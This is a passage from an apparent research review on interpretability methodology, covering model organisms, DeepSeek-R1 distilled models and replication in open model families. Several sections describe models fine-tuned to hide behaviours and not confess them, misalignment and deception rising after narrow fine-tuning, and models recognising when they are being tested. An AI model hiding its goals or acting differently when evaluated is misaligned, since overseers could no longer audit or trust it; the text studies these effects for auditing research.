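Several groups tried to make better model organisms in 2026. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. They taught each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess it in two ways, which produced 56 organisms. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than those trained on example conversations. Among models with the weaker training against confession, interpretability tools raised an auditing agent's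 average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models but made almost no difference on the conversation-trained ones.

In June, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reported that released model organisms often followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences than their starting models. Some also repeated their training material unprompted. Of 18,584 texts from AuditBench's document-trained Qwen models, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI system or company from the training documents. Commenters disputed how serious the damage was. One pointed out that a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow precise instructions less well.

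Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects interpretability when the behaviour is equally strong. They built 61 model organisms on OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B with three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, and adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it about equally often. For the most realistic organisms, they added examples of the habit to the data for OLMo's own DPO stage and reran that stage. These were often among the hardest to interpret.

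That approach requires the developer's post-training data, which weight-only releases don't include. Distillation is an alternative, and the researchers tested it by training new models on text written by model organisms that had a different base model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, identified the habit in 16.3% of tests on the distilled models, compared with 41.1% on directly trained ones.

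In contrast to the 2025 results, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data did not reliably hide the habit. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, accuracy fell in two, rose in two and barely changed in four. The strength of the planted property may explain part of the disagreement. Szablewski and colleagues kept that strength constant, whereas in the earlier experiment mixing had also weakened the models' belief in the false facts. The two studies also used different methods to detect the property.

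Wang and colleagues go further and advise against mixing in chat data without a specific need. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the organism's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the starting model's. Their organisms had almost no readable trace in the activations before mixing, so there was little to remove. A researcher should therefore measure the trace first and add unrelated data only if there is one.

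The researchers recommend training with DPO rather than SFT, because DPO preserved more of the model's medical accuracy, and then moving the weights partway back towards the starting model. In one organism that recommended aggressive treatment to young patients, keeping 80% of the weight change left the bias as strong as before, but keeping 60% or less brought it below the researchers' threshold. It isn't clear whether better-preserved organisms are generally easier or harder to interpret. Those with a racial bias revealed more about it when they had kept more medical accuracy, while those with a gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their chat quality.

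### The same data from different starting weights

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on the same 13 datasets, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside each dataset. If r is the rate of a behaviour, they calculated the shift as:

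shift = [r(after) − r(before)] / [1 − r(before)]

If a model gave deceptive answers 50% of the time before training and 75% after, its shift would be 0.5, because the rate rose halfway from 50% to 100%. The table shows the average shift over all behaviours and datasets, and two checks for general damage.

| Starting model | Average shift | Change in capability, in points | Change in coherent answers, in points |
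|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

A researcher who had used only Ministral would have concluded that these datasets cause widespread misalignment, and one who had used only Qwen3.8 that they do almost nothing. The starting model also affected which behaviours changed. Gemma 4 shifted by 0.425 on deception but by less than 0.07 on every other behaviour.

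Twelve of the datasets had matched controls with the same prompts and good answers, and these produced almost no shift, so the content of the bad answers caused most of the change within each model. The differences between models are harder to explain. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect lost capability. Qwen3.8 is unusual in that only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, and LoRA did not change the parts of the other 48 that combine information across tokens. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this may be why the model barely changed. They also trained each combination with only one seed, and they used the same learning rate for all of them, which may have been a stronger treatment for some models than for others.

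Pretraining is another possible cause, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial task in which the researchers controlled all the pretraining data. For outputs that were harder to learn, bad behaviour spread from narrow fine-tuning to other areas only if the pretraining data had included such behaviour. It is not known whether this holds for real language models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four language models with different pretraining data, including one with extra examples of well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three datasets, so these differences in pretraining did not prevent the effect.

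A model's activations before fine-tuning can partly predict the outcome. Zhang and colleagues used these activations, recorded on test questions, to predict how harmful the answers to each question would be after training. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. They worked with activations from both the base and the instruction-tuned model, but they don't identify the pretraining text responsible.

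A claim about a fine-tuning result should name the starting weights, because the result may depend on them. "Insecure code causes misalignment" is too broad if the researcher tested only one model. Such an experiment can support a narrower claim, such as "Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on this insecure code, with these LoRA settings, increased harmful answers on other subjects, and fine-tuning it on secure code did not." Repeating the experiment with other starting models would show how widely the result holds.

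A negative result needs the same care. Before concluding that a dataset can't produce a mechanism, the researcher should check that the model learned the training examples, then try full fine-tuning and a second starting model. Even then, the result applies only to the data and settings tried, as with the failed attempt to reproduce Gemma's introspection.

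## Using DeepSeek-R1 distilled models to study reasoning training

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of six Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on long written solutions from its own reasoning models. The fine-tuning was on a much larger scale than most researchers could manage themselves. The starting weights are also public, so researchers often compare each model before and after to study what reasoning training changes inside it.

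DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train the teacher, R1, but trained the six distilled models with supervised fine-tuning alone. Researchers can therefore use the distilled models to study what a model learns by imitating written reasoning, but these models may be a poor guide to what reinforcement learning does.

### The six models and their ancestors

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, list the model that each distilled model started from, and DeepSeek's release page gives the same list.

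| Distilled model | Starting model | Kind of starting model | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base, specialized in mathematics | 0.0001 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base, specialized in mathematics | 0.00008 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | General base | 0.00005 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | General base | 0.00007 |
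| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | General base | 0.00006 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.00002 |

DeepSeek calls all six starting models "base models", although the largest had already been through Meta's post-training. Other pages can name the wrong starting model. Nvidia's page for the 8B distilled model gives Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while DeepSeek lists Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek's list deserves more trust because DeepSeek trained the model, and comparing the weights with both candidates would show which one it used. A researcher who took the Instruct model as the "before" would mix the effects of Meta's post-training with those of distillation.

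### What DeepSeek discloses about the training set

DeepSeek has not released the training examples, but Guo and colleagues describe them in some detail. The set contains 804,745 examples, including 395,285 on mathematics, 211,129 on code and 177,812 on general subjects such as writing and role-play. The examples average 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion in total, and DeepSeek trained each distilled model on them two or three times.

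DeepSeek made the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples by sampling several answers to each question and keeping only correct ones. It also removed answers that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The reasoning came from a checkpoint saved after the first of R1's two RL stages, although the release page describes the samples as generated by DeepSeek-R1. Many of the non-reasoning examples came from the SFT data of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model.

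People also shaped the style of R1's reasoning. Before R1's first RL stage, annotators took solutions from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained with RL alone, and rewrote them to sound more conversational. A language model then rewrote more solutions in the same style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues state that R1's vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect choices by DeepSeek's engineers.

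This history affects how to interpret words such as "Wait", which many studies treat as a sign of reasoning. In R1-Zero, "wait" was nearly absent early in RL and became common only after step 8,000 of 10,400, so RL can produce the habit. A distilled model instead learned it from text shaped by RL, rewriting and filtering.

### Why the models fall short of a natural experiment

The six distilled models started from models that differ in more than size, which limits their value as a natural experiment. They were trained on the same dataset, come from two model families and range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and the weights from before and after training are public. But comparing the 7B and 14B Qwen models also compares a mathematics specialist with a general model, and comparing Qwen 7B with Llama 8B changes both the family and the specialization. The 14B and 32B models are the best match,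 though even they were trained with different learning rates.

DeepSeek also did not release copies of the same starting models trained for equally long on other text, which could serve as controls. Without them, a researcher who finds a change in a distilled model can't tell whether it came from the written reasoning, the mathematics and code, or the amount of further training.

An RL-trained version of one of the same starting models would also have been useful. Guo and colleagues give the training settings for DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained with RL, but the release page lists only R1-Zero, R1 and the six distilled models.

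### A backtracking direction in the base model

Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning that they abandon one line of thought and try another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. They had the distilled 8B model solve 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. They then ran the base and distilled models on the same solutions and computed a direction from each model's activations h at layer 10:

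v = mean(h, shortly before backtracking) − mean(h, all solutions)

The activations came from 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Taking them that early makes it less likely that the direction simply represents the word "Wait".

Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" about as often as adding its own direction did. Neither direction had this effect in the base model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation repurposed a representation the base model already had. The pattern was nearly the opposite for refusal in Llama, where the base model's refusal direction had little effect in the instruction-tuned model.

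Ward and colleagues present the result as an existence proof and acknowledge that they studied only one distilled model. The direction was also active in much of the text where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. Adding it induced backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones, and adding random noise also made "Wait" somewhat more common. They suspect that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

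The base model's direction came from text that the distilled model had written, so the base model represents something relevant when it reads such text, but it may not produce the same signal when it solves a problem itself. The cosine similarity is also hard to interpret alone, because two related models reading the same tokens will have similar activations anyway. The similarity of their directions for another kind of reasoning step would provide a baseline.

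Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could serve as a partial control. If the base model's direction also made the Instruct model backtrack, ordinary post-training would be enough to connect the direction to backtracking, without training on R1's reasoning.

### Hesitation without much effect on accuracy

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* also found that hesitation in a distilled model depends heavily on its base model. The researchers used about 229,000 sparse features to approximate how distillation had changed the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They traced words such as "wait" to roughly 5,600 of these features (2.5%), which acted largely through computations the base model already performed. Removing them more than halved the length of the approximate model's answers without reducing its accuracy on three of four benchmarks, so counting "wait" is a poor way to measure reasoning ability.

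Most of the features had no obvious connection to the style of reasoning. A language model classified about 48% as general language, 37% as technical content and only 9% as reasoning. It would therefore be wrong to treat most differences between the 7B models as reasoning mechanisms, although some of these features may only make small adjustments to the base model's computations.

The unreleased data also limited this study. The researchers had to train their approximation on 50,000 solutions from another reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and the approximation remained less accurate than the distilled model. Fully fine-tuning the MLP layers on the substitute data left a similar gap. When they instead approximated QwQ-32B, so that the data matched the model, the approximation came close to QwQ-32B's accuracy.

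### Rebuilding the difference from a few vectors

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared distilled models with RL-trained ones. For the RL group they used Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family whose developers applied RL directly to Qwen2.5 base models. They tried to rebuild the difference between each base and its reasoning model from a few simple parts:

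1. Collect the reasoning model's activations as it answers about 12,000 questions, and average them over each sentence. Train a very small sparse autoencoder that sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as "problem decomposition" or "numeric computation".
2. Run the base model on the reasoning model's solutions and find the tokens it would not have chosen. Use the reasoning model's activations to assign each of these tokens a category.
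3. Train one steering vector per category, so that adding it to the base model's activations makes the reasoning model's token more likely. A small network sets the strength.
4. Let the base model solve new problems. Wherever the two models disagree on the next token, let the reasoning model choose the category, and add that category's vector to the base.

The result is a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model decides when to steer it. The share of the improvement that it recovers is:

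recovery = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on MATH-500, this is (66.4 − 61.0) / (97.5 − 61.0), or about 15%. The table gives the MATH-500 scores for all nine pairs and the average recovery over three mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Reasoning model | Start | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
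| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62% |
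| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B (SFT, then RL) | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20% |

Venhoff and colleagues report average recoveries of about 76% for the RL-trained models and 11% for the distilled ones. The four distilled models alone average about 8%, and the 11% figure fits only if the average includes QwQ-32B.

Both the vectors and the categories mattered. In two of the RL pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the tests. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model.

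Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation also teaches new ones.

### Does RL teach when and distillation teach how?

The comparison at 32 billion parameters supports this conclusion best. The distilled and RL-trained models both start from Qwen2.5-32B and end with similar scores, yet the hybrids recover 20% and 68%, a difference that neither size nor base model can explain.

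The smaller models make the overall averages look more decisive than they are. At 1.5 billion parameters, the distilled model started from Qwen2.5-Math and the RL-trained one from the general Qwen2.5. Their final MATH-500 scores were also far apart, at 93.4 and 58.6. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery to the vectors, partly because they argue that the two kinds of model perform similarly at comparable sizes. That isn't true at this size, and a small improvement may be easier to reproduce with a few vectors than a large one.

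The training text could also explain part of the difference, even at 32 billion parameters. Open-Reasoner-Zero learned from its own outputs, so its solutions probably stay close to what its base would write. The distilled models learned to imitate a much larger model with an edited, conversational style. Vectors trained to predict the distilled models' next tokens have to reproduce that style as well as the reasoning. In the 14B distilled pair, 82% of the steering on MATH-500 was for restating the problem and 17% for "metacognitive markers", whereas the most common category in the 32B RL pair was performing calculations.

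Low recovery could therefore occur even if the base model had the mechanisms, because a few vectors might fail to convey an unfamiliar way of writing. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that limitations in how they trained the vectors might explain the result.

The hybrid's high recovery shows that the RL-trained models' bases need guidance on only about 5% to 12% of tokens, but not that they could have supplied this guidance themselves. The reasoning model runs alongside the base throughout, choosing where to intervene and which vector to use, and its solutions to about 9,800 questions shaped the vectors.

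Researchers could separate the effect of the training method from that of the training text by training Qwen2.5-32B with SFT on correct solutions from Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B. If the resulting model still recovered about 68%, the low figure for the distilled model would probably come from DeepSeek's data. If recovery fell to about 20%, SFT itself would be the likelier cause.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) narrowed their claim as their study grew. The October 2025 version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* covered three base models and four reasoning models and reported recovery of up to 91%. It concluded that models acquire most reasoning mechanisms in pretraining and learn when to use them in post-training, but its abstract did not separate RL from distillation. A later abstract on the conference's website, under the same title, made that distinction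 and covered five RL-trained models and four distilled ones.

The final version has four of each and puts QwQ-32B in a mixed category. The earlier count suggests that QwQ-32B had been in the RL group, where its 20% would lower the final average from 76% to 65%. The title did not change, but it now describes only the RL-trained models, so anyone who cites it as a finding about R1 distilled models has the result backwards.

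### Neurons shared by two siblings

In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about distillation. They searched Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for neurons (single numbers in the model's activations) that help it solve problems. Their method scores each neuron by how much it contributes to the correctness of a whole solution, using gradients computed as the neuron's value rises from zero to its normal level. They then amplified the same neurons in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without repeating the search.

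| Test | Distilled model | With the neurons amplified |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.2% | 78.0% |
| MATH-500 | 60.6% | 63.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 30.0% |

Li and colleagues infer that distillation preserves and strengthens the base model's reasoning mechanisms, but they compared the distilled model with the Instruct version, not with its base. DeepSeek trained the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the Instruct version presumably comes from the same base. The neurons may matter in both models because both inherited them. Testing this requires running the search on the shared base.

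The experiment on the distilled model also did not include random neurons as a control. In the Instruct model, amplifying random neurons raised the AIME 2024 score from 10.0% to 16.7%. Amplifying the most active neurons raised it to 20.0%, the same score as amplifying the neurons Li and colleagues selected. The AIME tests are so short that the large gains in the table amount to only four and five more correct answers.

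Li and colleagues also had the models choose the most likely token at every step. Guo and colleagues found that this makes models that produce long reasoning repeat themselves more, which might help explain why the distilled model scored only 60.6% on MATH-500 in Li and colleagues' tests but 93.4% in Venhoff and colleagues' tests. An intervention that only interrupted repetition could raise the score without strengthening any reasoning mechanism.

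Even with better controls, the two studies could both be right. A distilled model may keep its parent's useful neurons and also learn things that a few vectors can't reproduce in the parent. Ward and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since the direction existed in the Llama base but triggered backtracking only after distillation.

### How open reproductions supply the missing control

Other groups have repeated the distillation with data that anyone can inspect. Hugging Face trained *OpenR1 Distill 7B* from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 350,000 checked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics, code and science. It is meant to match the reasoning ability of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Alibaba still keeps the base model's pretraining data secret.

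If a mechanism appears in both distilled models but not in their starting models, the public solutions are enough to produce it. If it appears only in DeepSeek's model, the unreleased data or a different training setting may be responsible. Hugging Face changed how its starting model encodes token positions so that it could handle longer texts. Researchers should therefore compare Hugging Face's distilled model with this altered starting model, and check that the alteration didn't itself change the mechanism.

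A researcher can also use public examples to train the control models that DeepSeek did not release. The table lists four versions to train from the same starting weights, with the same questions and settings.

| Training text | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| R1's full solutions | Whether the public data produces the mechanism |
| Short solutions without visible reasoning | Whether the mechanism needs long reasoning or only practice on these subjects |
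| R1's solutions with the backtracking removed | Whether the model needs examples of backtracking |
| Correct solutions by the starting model itself | Whether the mechanism needs a stronger teacher |

The versions should train on similar numbers of tokens, since R1's solutions are much longer than the short ones. For the backtracking direction, the researcher would run the same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, then add the base model's direction to each trained version. If the direction triggered backtracking only in versions trained on examples of backtracking, its connection to the behaviour would come from those examples.

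Because of contamination, tests of the Qwen models should not rely on MATH-500 alone. An RL run from the same starting weights on the same questions would complete the comparison that Open-Reasoner-Zero only partly provides.

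## Repeating a finding in a fully open model family

Even Hugging Face's open reproduction of the R1 distillation depends on a Qwen base model whose pretraining text is secret. To study the effects of every training stage, a researcher has to repeat the finding in a fully open family such as OLMo, Pythia or SmolLM. The result then describes that family, and it helps explain Qwen or Llama only if they share the same mechanism.

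### The procedure in five steps

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* illustrates most of the procedure. It searched Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Nemotron models, as well as Olmo 3, for a direction that indicates whether the model is being tested.

1. Restate the finding without the original model's layer, head or latent numbers. "Layer 20 of Qwen3 8B detects tests" makes no prediction about Olmo. A version that does is: "At some layer, the average difference between activations on prompts that mention a real user and prompts that mention an evaluator separates ordinary chats from benchmark questions, and subtracting it makes the model talk about being tested." In the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the direction worked at the last token only in the earliest layers, so a search limited to the middle layers would have missed it there.

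2. Confirm that the open model shows the behaviour on the same prompts. A judge model found at least a weak sign of awareness in 5.4% of Qwen3 8B's replies to an honesty benchmark and in 3.2% of Olmo 3 7B's. If the open model lacks the behaviour, failing to find the mechanism there says little about the original. Gao and Gao tried their label-learning task on six checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, but the model was at chance on all of them and so revealed nothing about how the circuit forms.

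3. Repeat the search and the intervention from scratch, using the open model's own activations and the same selection rules and controls. Steering towards "evaluator" raised the judge's average score, on a scale from 0 to 3, by up to 1.5 in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. The effect had the same sign in all three, but its size varied more than sevenfold.

4. Run the stage or data test that only the open model allows. In Olmo 3 7B, the share of replies with signs of awareness rose from 0.5% in the base model to 3.7% after SFT, and was 3.2% in the final model. At 32 billion parameters it rose from 0.9% to 3.4% at SFT, and then from 3.8% to 6.1% at the last stage. Some of the jump at SFT may come from the test itself, because the base models answered without a reasoning mode. When comparing pretraining checkpoints across families, researchers should count tokens instead of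 steps. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that a step covers about 2.1 million tokens in Pythia and 4.2 million in OLMo 2.

5. Return to the weight-only model with a prediction that could fail. The Olmo results suggest that the base version of Qwen3 8B should already separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The study didn't check this, but anyone can, because Alibaba has released that base.

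Writing the prediction down before running the test helps with the last step. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) studied puzzles with several correct solutions, where models tend to return the same one every time. Hou and Tang proposed that a model usually gives the solution that a search would reach by first filling in the item with the fewest options. They committed each predicted answer to version control before testing this on Qwen3 30B and Gemma 4 26B. On puzzles where this rule and a simple search in name order led to different solutions, the rule matched the models' answers more often than the name-order search did, by 45 percentage points for Qwen and 26 for Gemma.

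A claim about training data becomes weaker when researchers move from a fully open model back to one released as weights only. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a way to stop models from reproducing memorized text. For OLMo 7B, the researchers took 634 passages from its training corpus. For Llama 2 7B, they had to use a public substitute corpus, so they could show that the method suppressed text the model could reproduce, but could not confirm that Meta had trained on it.

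### What counts as the same mechanism

Two models can share a mechanism in at least three senses, and a match in one doesn't guarantee a match in the others.

| Sense | What the models share | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | The same answers, including the same mistakes | Give both models the same prompts in comparable formats |
| Same algorithm | The same intermediate steps | Change one step in each model and check that the outputs change in the same way |
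| Matching components | Heads or features with corresponding roles | Find them by function in each model, disable them, and compare with random components |

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* divides the last sense further, by whether components match in function, relative depth, when they form during training, how they interact with other components, or geometry. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so finding "head 5" in both models is not evidence of a match.

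Testing for the same algorithm usually requires a guess about what the algorithm is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid this by making variants of each model. They alter only components outside the circuit for a task, so each variant should still use the original's algorithm. In each round they ask, for each of the two models, whether its activations are at least as similar to its own variant's as to the other model's. If s is the number of "yes" answers over n rounds, the score is:

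congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If each model is always more similar to its own variant than to the other model, s = 2n and the score is 0. If the other model is just as similar as the variant, about half the answers are "yes", so s ≈ n and the score is close to 1.

Sun and Toneva first checked the score on small networks that they had programmed to solve one problem in six ways. The average score between networks that sorted numbers and networks that counted them was 0.01. They then compared Pythia and GPT-2 models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". The average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the families. The method works only if the circuit is already known, so it can supplement the search in step 3 but can't replace it.

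Researchers can most easily test whether components match across models when the models share an ancestor. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced attention heads separately in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct and found three shared locations. Copying activations at those locations from one version into another reproduced the heads' effect. To do the same between Qwen and OLMo, a researcher would first have to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did.

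Different prompts can also make one model appear to have two mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits on one version of a task and measured how well they explained the model's behaviour on another. In the task about John and Mary, circuits found with names failed to transfer to letters, and vice versa, by more than the estimated noise in all three models tested. If a Qwen study used names and an OLMo study used letters, their circuits might differ even if the two models worked identically.

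### A circuit that recurred and one that did not

In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) repeated a Qwen2.5 finding in four other models. They built sequences from a few random tokens that recur in several fixed orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" depends on which order is in progress, so an induction head can't predict it by attending equally to every token that followed an earlier "c".

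They found induction heads that learn to attend to the right earlier case, supported by "context matching" heads. They counted a head as context matching if a probe could predict from its output, with more than 85% accuracy, whether the current group of tokens had the same order as the previous one. Disabling the context matching heads sharply reduced prediction accuracy in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, while disabling the same number of random heads reduced it much less. Disabling all the induction heads reduced accuracy in the two smaller models to chance.

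The results held in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 0.6B and the fully open SmolLM3 3B. Since the definition didn't specify layers, Saanum and colleagues could apply it to each model unchanged. The circuit therefore doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Alibaba's training data, and researchers could use SmolLM3's checkpoints to study when it forms in that model.

Xu (2026) got a different result on the task about John and Mary in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, an Ai2 model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Every word in the 500 prompts was a single token in all three tokenizers. The table shows how disabling each kind of attention head changed accuracy, in percentage points.

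| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the repeated name ("John") | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Attend to the correct name ("Mary") | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Accuracy before the change | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |

A researcher who had found that Qwen relies on previous-token heads for this task would have confirmed the finding in Pythia and rejected it in OLMo, although both models do the task well. For the two kinds of head that attend to names, Xu also disabled random heads from the same layers. On average, this lowered accuracy by far less than the 33, 32 and 18 points in the table. The 17-point loss in OLMo is less certain, because disabling random heads there lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8.8.

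The disagreement is less complete than Xu suggests. In OLMoE, disabling the heads that attend to "John" left accuracy unchanged but cut the margin between the two names' scores from 3.95 to 0.95, so those heads matter there too. When the models had to recall which city a person lived in, both OLMo and OLMoE depended most on previous-token heads, losing 32 and 38 points without them, although Xu writes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same main cause at a similar strength.

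### Why one open model is not enough

The training stage most responsible for a change can differ between two sizes of the same open model family. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured the branching factor (the range of plausible continuations) as OLMo 2 models wrote stories. At 7 billion parameters, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. At 13 billion, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. A researcher using OLMo 2 to explain Llama's narrow outputs would therefore blame either SFT or DPO, depending on which size they tested.

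Most of the reversal comes from SFT, whose effect was almost three times as large at 7 billion parameters, while DPO's effects were fairly similar at the two sizes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports using the same SFT mix for both sizes, so different SFT examples can't be the reason. Each size had its own DPO data, partly sampled from development models of that size.

That leaves size as a plausible cause, but the base models and training settings could also have contributed. OLMo 2's other sizes don't isolate the effect of size, because the 1B and 32B models used a slightly modified SFT mix. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) adds that the 7B and 13B models are each merged from several mid-training runs, but the 1B model is not. The reversal also comes from a single writing task.

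Weight-only families can also differ from one another, so an open model may resemble one but not another. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, compared the output layer, or readout matrix W, of base and instruction-tuned models. Singular value decomposition breaks W into directions ranked by strength, each favouring certain tokens. For each of the 30 strongest directions, Miyashita measured how similar the 20 most favoured tokens were to one another in W.

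In Gemma 2 2B, post-training changed these similarities by less than 0.003 and left the favoured tokens the same. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, several directions that had favoured punctuation and brackets came to favour words in several languages. The similarity score for one of these directions fell from 0.33 to 0.23. A change found in Qwen's output layer might therefore not occur in Gemma, and testing OLMo wouldn't show whether Llama is more like Qwen or Gemma.

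The comparison may exaggerate the change in Qwen, because Miyashita matched directions by rank. When two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in W can swap or mix their directions. Qwen's singular values are closer together than Gemma's, with the second to twentieth falling from 22.9 to 14.3, compared with 107 to 32 in Gemma. Measuring the relative change in the whole matrix, ‖W(instruct) − W(base)‖ / ‖W(base)‖, would avoid this problem.

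### Reading agreement and disagreement

A general claim becomes more credible when the finding recurs in an open family, especially one with a different architecture and training data. The repeated finding can also show that a training stage thought to be necessary isn't. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) scored how well OLMo 3 checkpoints distinguished sound statistics from fabricated ones. The score was 0.02 after SFT and 0.06 after the last round of RL, so the models barely distinguished them at any stage, and OLMo didn't need DPO or RL to acquire this weakness. If Qwen has the same weakness, it may still have acquired or lost it at different points in Alibaba's training.

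A finding may also appear in two model families because both learned from the same source. Olmo 3 Think was trained on examples written by other reasoning models, so finding the same style of reasoning in it and in an R1-distilled model isn't independent confirmation.

Disagreement has more possible explanations. It makes sense to check them in order of cost:

1. *Method.* Use the same prompts, intervention and outcome measure in both models, and repeat the search with other random seeds. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering at one layer had almost no effect on behaviour in three models, including Qwen3 8B. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found a large effect in Qwen3 8B with a different outcome measure, so the conflict can't be a difference between families. A weak probe is not evidence that steering will fail either. In *Do Probing and Steering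 Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a Gemma direction barely separated true from false statements (AUC 0.596) but still changed the model's answers. The search algorithm may be untested on the new architecture too. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, offers 13, of which its developers had tested only six beyond GPT-2. Running the algorithm on a circuit already known in the open model would show whether it works there.

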